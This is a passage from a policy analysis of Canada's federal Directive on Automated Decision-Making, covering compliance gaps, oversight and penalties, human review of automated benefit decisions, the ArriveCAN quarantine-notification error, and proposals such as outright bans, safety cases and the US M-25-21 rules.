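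The portal gives the date a department released its assessment but not the date it started using the system. To check whether an assessment was late, a reader has to find the launch date elsewhere. IRCC, for example, published the AIA for its Integrity Trends Analysis Tool on 28 December 2022 and launched the tool in 2023, so that assessment was on time. It published the visa triage assessment on 21 January 2022 and extended triage to applicants from all countries that same month, but the month alone does not establish which came first.

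The clearest case of a late assessment is Griffeye, an image-sorting tool that the federal police were already using when they assessed it. They released the assessment in March 2024, almost a year after the rule on timing became clear, which was late unless the tool's age exempted it. The police are not known to have explained this publicly.

Chinook, IRCC's spreadsheet tool, is harder to classify. If IRCC significantly modified it after April 2020, the assessment that seems to be in progress is years late. Otherwise, IRCC is doing more than the directive requires.

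Other apparent gaps have simple explanations. National Defence's AI-assisted recruitment campaign took place before the directive covered hiring. The Immigration and Refugee Board, the tribunal that hears refugee claims, reported in 2023 that it had done no AIAs and had bought no AI or automated decision-making services between March 2019 and September 2023. The lack of purchases makes a breach less likely, although the board could have built such software itself.

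When exceptions are not published, outsiders cannot tell whether a missing document reflects an approved exception, an exempt system or a breach.

### Oversight by TBS

TBS has done more to help departments comply than to catch those that don't. The 2023 text made the Chief Information Officer of Canada, a senior TBS official, responsible for issuing guidance, maintaining the AIA and working with other jurisdictions. It did not list monitoring compliance among those duties. The World Privacy Forum describes voluntary monthly meetings at which TBS staff answered questions and gave feedback on assessments.

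This approach suits departments that want to comply but find the questionnaire difficult. It does little about a department that never contacts TBS, perhaps because its staff have decided that their system is exempt. TBS would have to look for such systems itself, and it can now start with the AI Register.

TBS has one regular check, the Management Accountability Framework, which it uses to assess how well departments are run. IRCC told Parliament that it received a perfect score on the questions about the directive in the most recent assessment. Its reply did not list the questions or explain how TBS checked the answers. The score could mean that TBS examined the department's systems in detail, or only that it confirmed the impact assessments were on the portal.

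The division of responsibilities is also changing. In September 2026, the government launched Digital Transformation Canada, a new organisation to improve digital services. According to *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026), it will take over selected functions from TBS and other departments. The government's description does not specify whether oversight of the directive is among them. If the AIA team moved there, the people who check automation would be closer to those under pressure to expand it.

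### Auditors, the Privacy Commissioner and Parliament

No government-wide audit of compliance with the directive appears to exist. Several institutions could carry one out or examine part of the problem.

| Who | What they could check | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Departmental internal auditors | Whether their own department identified every covered system and met each requirement | They report within the department |
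| Auditor General | Compliance across several departments | Chooses a small number of audit subjects each year |
| Privacy Commissioner | How a system handles personal information | The Privacy Act does not require peer review or an AIA |
| Parliamentary committees | Any department's conduct, by calling officials and requesting documents | Members have limited time and technical support |

The Privacy Commissioner has investigated the effects of an automated system, as with the ArriveCAN error, but investigating one failure does not test whether other departments follow the directive. Internal auditors are probably best placed to find unassessed systems because they can inspect contracts, software inventories and staff procedures. A useful audit would start from those records, because the published assessments include only systems that a department has already recognised as covered by the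 directive.

A provincial audit illustrates what such work can uncover. Ontario has its own AI directive, which requires testing. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario examined a service that uses facial recognition to verify people's identity when they register for online government services. It found that the responsible ministry had not addressed gaps in the vendor's test reports, and it called for more testing for bias.

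A federal department could complete its Algorithmic Impact Assessment on time and truthfully report having test results, even if the vendor had left an important group of clients out of the tests. Counting published assessments would not reveal this fault. Someone has to read the results and compare them with what the directive requires. Peer reviewers can do this for systems at Level II and above, but they look at one system at a time and the department chooses them.

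In September 2023, Matthew Green, then the MP for Hamilton Centre, asked Parliament's most direct question about compliance. He asked every department for its assessments since March 2019, its contracts for AI services, any findings of non-compliance, and the consequences for those responsible. IRCC replied that nobody had found the department or any of its employees in breach.

That answer is weaker evidence than it sounds, because IRCC was reporting on itself, and a department can truthfully report no findings if nobody has looked. IRCC also did not explain in its reply how it had decided which of its systems the directive covered. Still, Green's question put the department's position on the public record, where a later auditor or committee could test it.

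### The proposed compliance reports

TBS acknowledged the need for better checks during the directive's fourth review, which aimed in part to "increase and verify departmental compliance". TBS's autumn 2024 consultation deck proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve both the AIA and a summary of compliance, which the department would send to TBS before launch. TBS would then publish an annual summary of departments' reports on the Open Government Portal.

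The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed making the Chief Information Officer responsible for monitoring how departments apply the directive and recommending action to them.

The summary would have given TBS a record of each new system and a senior official's signed statement that it complied. Having to sign would have given the official a good reason to ask whether the peer review was finished, but TBS would not have had to verify the statement. Departments would have submitted the summary before a system went into production, so the proposal did not clearly require one for systems already in use.

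Departments must now approve their AIAs, according to current guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. The Treasury Board probably also adopted some version of the pre-launch summary, but there is no similar evidence that it adopted the annual report.

TBS does not appear to have published an annual report. The Government of Canada's *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in government*, an index of official AI pages dated 2 October 2026, links to the AI strategy, the register, peer reviews and information about impact assessments, but not to a compliance summary. One could exist elsewhere on the portal. If the Board adopted the duty in June 2025, TBS has had more than a year to produce the first report.

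The report would provide the compliance rate that is now missing if TBS included a table showing, for each department, the number of covered systems and how many had been assessed, reviewed, approved and granted exceptions. The table would have to include older systems, or it would describe only the government's newest ones. A statement that departments had submitted 30 summaries would reveal little.

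The older duty to publish information on how effective and efficient systems are has been slow to take effect. On a wiki page from the time of the fourth review consultation, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat still listed guidance on that duty as "upcoming". Departments could have published results without the guidance, but they were less likely to do so in a consistent form.

### The June 2026 deadline

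Existing systems probably had to meet the 2025 text by 24 June 2026, but no official source discussed here confirms the date. Button, the technology vendor, gives that deadline for systems that departments developed or bought before 24 June 2025. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting an American AI risk framework to Canada, gives the same date but is unreliable on the directive's details. For example, it places peer review at Level III, although TBS requires it from Level II.

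The date is plausible because it falls exactly a year after the current directive took effect. In 2023, the Treasury Board also allowed a year to adapt existing systems.

That earlier transition was not a general deadline for full compliance. Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's side-by-side comparison shows that it applied to only five subsections, covering explanations, bias testing, data governance, peer review and Gender-based Analysis Plus. The November 2024 draft deleted the transition dates without proposing new ones, so the Board must have added any 2026 deadline later. Such a deadline may also apply only to certain duties.

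No public source shows how many systems met the deadline. New assessments on the portal around that date would be some evidence, but many existing systems already had an assessment and might have needed only a revised explanation or better monitoring. Outsiders would not see most of those changes. TBS could publish how many existing systems the deadline covered, how many complied, and why any others did not.

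### Penalties

The Treasury Board can respond to a breach, but the directive sets no fixed penalty for a missing AIA or a late peer review. The 2023 text referred readers to the Framework for the Management of Compliance, a general set of rules with separate appendices on consequences for institutions and for individuals.

The most drastic consequence for a department would be a loss of funding. But withholding money from a benefit programme because its software lacks an AIA could hurt the clients the directive is meant to protect. Lesser measures are more realistic, such as requiring a plan to correct the problem or asking for more frequent reports.

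Any consequences for an official who breaches the directive come through the ordinary rules of public employment. A deputy head can discipline an employee for misconduct, and serious cases can lead to suspension or dismissal. An honest mistake about whether the directive covers a piece of software would hardly justify such penalties. An official who knowingly launched a Level III system without approval would have a much weaker defence.

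In its 2024 draft, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) removed the section on consequences to avoid repeating provisions in the broader Policy on Service and Digital, not to abolish penalties. That policy is also changing. TBS's *Strategic plans, policies, standards and guidelines related to government digital services* describes a "reset" of how the government designs and delivers services, so the compliance provisions could move or change again.

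No penalty for breaching the directive is publicly known. IRCC had none to report in 2023 because it had no findings of non-compliance. Before the Board can consider a penalty, someone has to discover the system, establish that the directive covers it and show which duty the department missed. Departments hold most of the evidence needed to do this, and the person responsible for reporting a breach may work for the official who approved the system's launch.

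## Do the safeguards slow or block action that cannot be undone?

Safeguards can slow an automated decision at three points. Conditions that a department must meet before deployment can hold back the whole system. A human decision-maker can stop an individual case. A waiting period delays a decision's effect so that someone can challenge a mistake before it does harm. The directive sets pre-deployment conditions at every impact level and requires a human decision at Levels III and IV, but the 2023 text contains no waiting period.

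| Level | Before launch | In each decision | Before the decision takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Legal advice, testing and a published AIA | No person required | No delay |
| II | The same, plus a published review by one expert | No person required | No delay |
| III | The same as Level II, plus the deputy head's approval | A person makes the final decision | Only the time that person takes |
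| IV | The same as Level II, plus a second expert and the Treasury Board's approval | A person makes the final decision | Only the time that person takes |

The approvals and the rules on human decisions in this table come from the 2023 text. Current guidance confirms the other conditions.

The 2023 text also sets no interval between publication and launch. A department could publish the AIA and the peer review only hours before it starts using the system, which would leave outside experts no chance to raise a serious flaw before the first decisions.

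The Treasury Board does not seem to have added either kind of waiting period in 2025. TBS proposed none in its 2024 consultation and mentions none in its May 2026 guidance on the AIA. This is good evidence but not proof, because the guidance does not reproduce the whole directive.

Another limit is that gates mostly work only once. Das and colleagues describe the AIA as primarily an advance assessment. After launch, a system can keep making decisions on the same terms until the department changes it significantly or notices a problem. Even at Level IV, the ministers approve the system without seeing the cases it will help decide.

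Safeguards against irreversible action matter more when software can act as well as advise. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that the directive may extend to an AI agent that delegates tasks or carries out transactions. At Levels I and II, such an agent could decide to cancel a payment and then cancel it without human review.

### Stopping 10,000 benefits

Suppose a system compares benefit records with other government data and proposes to stop 10,000 people's payments. The programme's statute lets the department stop the payments immediately. The system is wrong about 5% of these people, so 500 are still entitled to the money.

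At Level II, the department can let the system stop all 10,000 payments at once. At Level III, an officer has to decide each case. The table is based on the assumption that ten officers work on the files for 7.5 hours a day and catch far more mistakes when they have time to read them.

| | Level II, no review | Level III, 30 seconds per file | Level III, 5 minutes per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' time | None | 83 hours | 833 hours |
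| Time to finish | Immediate | Just over 1 working day | About 11 working days |
| Mistakes caught (assumed) | None | 20% | 80% |
| People who wrongly lose payments | 500 | 400 | 100 |

The 2023 text would allow either speed at Level III, since a person makes the final decision in both cases. The delay depends entirely on how long officers take, so a department can cut it by nine-tenths by having them read less. The rates at which officers catch mistakes are invented, but thirty seconds is barely enough to open a file, and evidence suggests that people correct automated advice best when they have time and independent information.

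The 833 hours of careful review are a modest amount of work, about half a year for one officer, and under these assumptions they spare 400 people a wrongful loss of income. The larger obstacle is that the department might never have to do the review, because reversibility adds so few points to the AIA score that a system like this could plausibly fall at Level II.

Slow review also gives less warning than one might expect. If the benefit is paid monthly and the department sends no letter, people may learn of the decision only when a payment doesn't arrive, so the officers could finish all 10,000 files before anyone complains. Under TBS's 2024 proposal for Levels I and II, staff would have been notified of undesirable outputs and could have overridden them, but the payments might already have stopped by then.

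With a waiting period, the department could instead write to all 10,000 people and keep paying them for another 30 days. The 500 people with a valid claim could send evidence while they still had an income. A surge of complaints in the first week could also lead the department to suspend the whole batch of decisions before anyone lost money.

If the benefit is $1,000 a month, that protection would cost the department $9.5 million in payments to the 9,500 people who were no longer entitled to it. Having to repay the money could also be hard on them. A department could lower the cost by delaying only the riskiest decisions, such as those that would leave people unable to pay rent. Some programmes may already have notice periods in their own statutes. Where they do not, a client who needs the decision suspended generally has to ask the department or seek a stay in court.

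### The ArriveCAN error

A fault in the federal ArriveCAN app showed how these safeguards can fail even when officers make the right decisions. The app collected vaccination and travel details from people entering Canada during the COVID-19 pandemic. Fully vaccinated travellers were exempt from the 14-day quarantine, but on 28 June 2022 the Canada Border Services Agency released version 3.0 of the app, which began sending some of them instructions to quarantine anyway.

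The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, in *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023), traced the fault to a field that recorded whether a traveller was exempt from quarantine. When users on Apple devices selected the travellers for a trip, saved the form and came back later to finish it, the app never calculated the field and left it at its default value, "false". It then sent them notifications and emails telling them to quarantine and report on their health, or risk a fine of up to $5,000.

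About 10,200 people received these messages. The Public Health Agency of Canada, which enforced the quarantine, got the same wrong data, so its staff could call people who did not respond and treat them as though they had to quarantine.

| Date | What happened | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June 2022 | The border agency released version 3.0 | 0 |
| 14 July 2022 | The agency identified the fault | 16 |
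| 20 July 2022 | A new version fixed it | 22 |
| 26 July 2022 | The Public Health Agency emailed the people affected | 28 |
| 30 May 2023 | The border agency reported that it had corrected its records | 336 |

A traveller who received the message on 28 June and obeyed it would have finished quarantine on 12 July, two days before the agency identified the fault, so the correction came too late to shorten it. The Commissioner does not report how many people stayed home, and staff on the support lines told vaccinated callers to ignore the messages, so the number may be well below 10,200.

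#### The assessment that existed

The app did have an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which the Public Health Agency completed in October 2021. The Government of Canada lists its release date as 27 October. According to the government's record, the assessment covered software that scanned travellers' proof of vaccination and put the system at Level II.

The Public Health Agency reasoned that the effects were reversible and brief because a border officer would check any proof of vaccination that the app failed to recognise. That was sensible for a scanning failure, but the agency's example did not cover a wrong instruction that reached the traveller after the officer had finished.

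The timing of the assessment is disputed. In testimony published by openparliament.ca, a witness named Malone said the only assessment he knew of came a year and a half after the app was introduced, and that the government did not repeat it when it made significant updates. He said the June 2022 fault came from an update that added an advance customs declaration to the Apple version. The Commissioner describes the fault without mentioning that feature.

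The 2021 version of the directive required an assessment before a system went into production and an update when its functionality changed. If the directive covered the whole app from the start, the assessment was very late. It may have been on time for the scanning of vaccination records, which the government must have added after vaccines became available. By Malone's timeline, the app appeared around the directive's April 2020 cut-off, so part of it might have been exempt.

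Under TBS's exemption for clear legal rules, a department could argue today that the part of the app that failed falls outside the directive, because it applied criteria set out in an emergency order, such as whether a traveller had valid proof of vaccination. Yet thousands of people were told to stay home because of the error.

#### Whether the safeguards would have caught it

Peer review before the original launch could not have found a fault that appeared in June 2022. A new AIA for version 3.0 might have prompted the team to think about what had changed, but the AIA is a questionnaire and would not have tested the code.

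The border agency ran more than 1,800 test cases on version 3.0 and more than 2,700 regression tests, which check that existing features still work after a change. None caught the fault. The 2021 directive would have added little because the tests it required concerned bias in the data.

The agency argued that no organisation can find every error before a release. The Commissioner agreed, but found no evidence that saving a form and returning to it on an Apple device was unusual. The agency had also foreseen the harm. Since at least 27 April 2022, its contact page had offered a form for vaccinated travellers who received quarantine notifications by mistake. The Commissioner concluded that an institution should identify the errors that would hurt people most and test rigorously for them.

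Monitoring was the best remaining chance to catch the fault. Because the fault affected only 0.5% of submissions during the period, the app's overall accuracy would still have looked very good, and the Commissioner accepted that passive monitoring would probably have missed the problem. But the Commissioner thought that complaints from vaccinated travellers should have led to a correction within days. The agency could also have compared the app's answer with the one on the border officer's screen, which was different for the affected travellers.

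The AIA relied on the officers more than on any other safeguard, but the system's design bypassed them. They used a separate application that calculated the quarantine requirement independently. It correctly showed the affected travellers as exempt and did not display ArriveCAN's wrong result, so the officers let the travellers through without telling them to quarantine. ArriveCAN's record changed only when an officer edited something, and because the officers saw nothing to edit, ArriveCAN kept its wrong result and acted on it.

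A higher impact level would probably not have prevented this. The process already included an officer in every case where someone had to quarantine, so it would have appeared to meet the main condition for Level III. The Commissioner expected something more specific for adverse decisions with serious effects:

- An identifiable person takes a clear action, such as selecting an option or signing a form, to make the decision.
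- The institution records the information that person relied on.
- That action, and nothing else, triggers the consequences.

Under this design, the quarantine messages would not have been sent, because no officer had ordered a quarantine. Checking for an officer's order would suit urgent decisions better than a waiting period, because the check takes almost no time. Delaying a necessary quarantine for several days would defeat its purpose.

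The investigation also shows that a statutory duty can add protection. The Commissioner applied the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Ewert* to section 6(2) of the Privacy Act and found that the duty of accuracy covers data that software generates about a person. The border agency denied breaking the Act and in February 2023 refused to correct its records. On the day the Commissioner's special report reached Parliament, the agency said it had corrected them, which suggests that publicity prompted the change after the recommendation alone had failed.

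### Does compliance hold up useful projects?

There appears to be no public case of a department delaying, redesigning or dropping a system because of the directive. IRCC's choice of a simple decision tree for visa triage predates the directive, so it does not count as one.

This absence is weak evidence that the gates never stop anything. A team that abandons a project after a poor first AIA has no final assessment to publish, and a team that switches to a safer model publishes an assessment of the new one. Published assessments would therefore under-represent the cases where the gates worked. TBS could find out how common these cases are by asking departments how many projects they changed or cancelled after the first assessment.

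Figures on the time needed are almost as scarce. The figures of 35 minutes for an earlier questionnaire and one to three months for a peer review exclude the time spent negotiating a contract with an expert, translating the results and waiting for approval. Treasury Board approval at Level IV could add much more time, but nobody has published a figure for it.

Critics of heavy regulation can fairly point out that delay also harms people. If new software would shorten the wait for a benefit by two weeks for 5,000 applicants a month, a three-month delay would leave 15,000 people waiting two weeks longer than necessary. Some might miss rent payments, the sort of harm the safeguards are supposed to prevent. A department can reduce the delay by running the peer review alongside its final tests.

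Frequent updates are harder to reconcile with the directive. The border agency developed 177 updates to ArriveCAN across three platforms in two and a half years, roughly one every five days. The emergency orders behind the app came up for renewal every 30 or 60 days, so a three-month peer review could have outlasted the rule the software was meant to apply. The agency told the Commissioner that changing requirements had "forced compromises to established best practices".

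The Commissioner accepted that the agency might deserve some latitude at the start of a crisis, but not two years into the pandemic. The agency also had not identified any urgent rule change that caused the fault. Afterwards, it added 100 regression tests for the app's save feature, automated its regression testing and began testing the live version after each release. These measures fit a fast schedule much better than repeated peer reviews would. TBS could similarly require each department to keep a short list of its most harmful possible errors and test for them before every release.

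### A government that approves itself

The opposite complaint is that the pre-launch checks are too weak because the executive controls all of them. No independent regulator, court or parliamentary committee has to approve a launch.

Those who approve automation also have reasons to want it. In guidance issued in 2026, the Government of Canada asks departments to plan their transformation into "AI-enabled organizations". *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the government will spend $1 billion on adopting AI while staying on course to cut the public service by 10% by 2029. A department with fewer officers and the same number of clients has a reason to approve software that handles cases without an officer.

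The cuts could weaken review at Level III without any change to the directive. With nine officers instead of ten, five-minute reviews of the 10,000 benefit files would take just over 12 working days instead of 11, a small difference for one batch. The larger danger is that managers with a growing backlog would ask for two-minute reviews. No public evidence shows this happening, and the department could use the time automation saves on simple files to examine difficult ones more closely.

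Parliament is unlikely to pass a general AI law. According to *SCITUS*, the government confirmed in its national strategy of 4 June 2026 that it would rely on targeted measures, such as privacy reform and rules for particular sectors, instead of a single AI act. NUPGE, a union federation representing public-sector workers, complained in *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) that strong legislation and regulation were missing. Its president, Bert Blundon, called for "effective and enforceable rules". NUPGE has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, and its complaint is about the national strategy as a whole, not the directive. But its point about enforcement also applies to the directive, since a client cannot sue simply because a department skipped a safeguard.

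Internal approval has some advantages because a deputy head knows the programme, can order changes quickly and is accountable to a minister. Outside regulators can be slow and may know little about how a benefit works in practice. Internal approval is hardest to defend when a decision could cause permanent harm, because a minister cannot repair that harm by answering for it later in Parliament.

### Banning some uses outright

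In its 2024 consultation, TBS proposed going beyond conditional gates and declaring some uses of AI unacceptable. Its examples were:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause harm or restrict their freedom
- scoring people in ways that lead to unjustified surveillance or censorship
- using biometric data to infer traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation
- collecting facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
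- identifying people remotely and in real time in public spaces, with limited exceptions
- recognising emotions, for example to judge someone's skills or the risk they pose
- predicting that a person or group will commit an offence solely from AI profiling or an assessment of personality.

A ban is the strongest way to block an action, because no mitigation score or approval can override it. TBS also proposed a broader test, under which AI should not pose undue risks to clients and should have a sound scientific basis. Terms such as "undue" would have left much to departments' judgment.

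The bans would have blocked some actions with lasting effects, such as taking police action against someone based solely on a predicted crime score. But the word "solely" would have created a loophole, because a department could add an officer who nearly always agreed with the score. The bans also focused on particular technologies and purposes, so they would not have covered software that stops disability benefits or assesses the danger of removing someone from Canada, even if its mistakes were permanent.

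It is unclear what happened to the proposal. TBS planned to put the bans in two companion instruments, the Policy on Service and Digital and the Directive on Service and Digital, and make the Chief Information Officer of Canada responsible for defining unacceptable uses. The Treasury Board amended both instruments in 2025. TBS's announcement, *Amendments to the Policy on Service and Digital*, describes the overall aims as applying the requirements equally to internal services and preparing for wider digital transformation. That description does not suggest major new prohibitions, but it does not establish that the Board rejected the bans. TBS's own position may not have been settled, since it asked for advice on its approach to bans in 2024.

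### Safety cases

In *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the AI governance and safety organisation AIGS Canada recommends mandatory safety cases for advanced AI in federal institutions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The organisation wants safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation, along with continuous monitoring, stronger human oversight and planning for different scenarios.

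A safety case would require the department to name each serious hazard and show how it controls that hazard. Good answers about data could not then offset a bad answer about whether the effects are permanent, as they can in the AIA.

For the 10,000 benefits, the department might name the hazard as someone losing their home after a wrongful stop. It could then have independent officers examine a random sample of 1,000 proposed stops. If they found 50 mistakes, the department would expect about 500 among all 10,000 and would have to explain why its notices, reviews and waiting periods made that number acceptable. For ArriveCAN, the obvious hazard was an exempt traveller being ordered to quarantine, and the department would have had to show that the app could not send such an order without an officer's decision.

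Safety cases take time and expertise, and a full one for software that handles camping permits would be a waste of money. They can also become a formality if the same department writes and approves them. The comparison with nuclear power and aviation is only partly valid, because those industries answer to specialist regulators that can refuse permission. TBS could start by requiring safety cases only for decisions that are difficult to reverse, whatever their AIA score, and by letting someone outside the department reject inadequate safety cases.

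### Stopping systems that do not comply

The United States has a firmer default rule than Canada for systems that miss their safeguards. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-25-21, which gave federal agencies a year to apply minimum practices to high-impact AI, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring and human oversight. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer must find in writing that compliance would increase the overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and publish summaries of them. The executive branch is still supervising itself, and a generous waiver could keep a dangerous system running. But an agency can continue without the safeguards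 only if a named official gives a reason in public, whereas the Canadian directive's 2023 text leaves the Treasury Board to decide what, if anything, follows from a breach.
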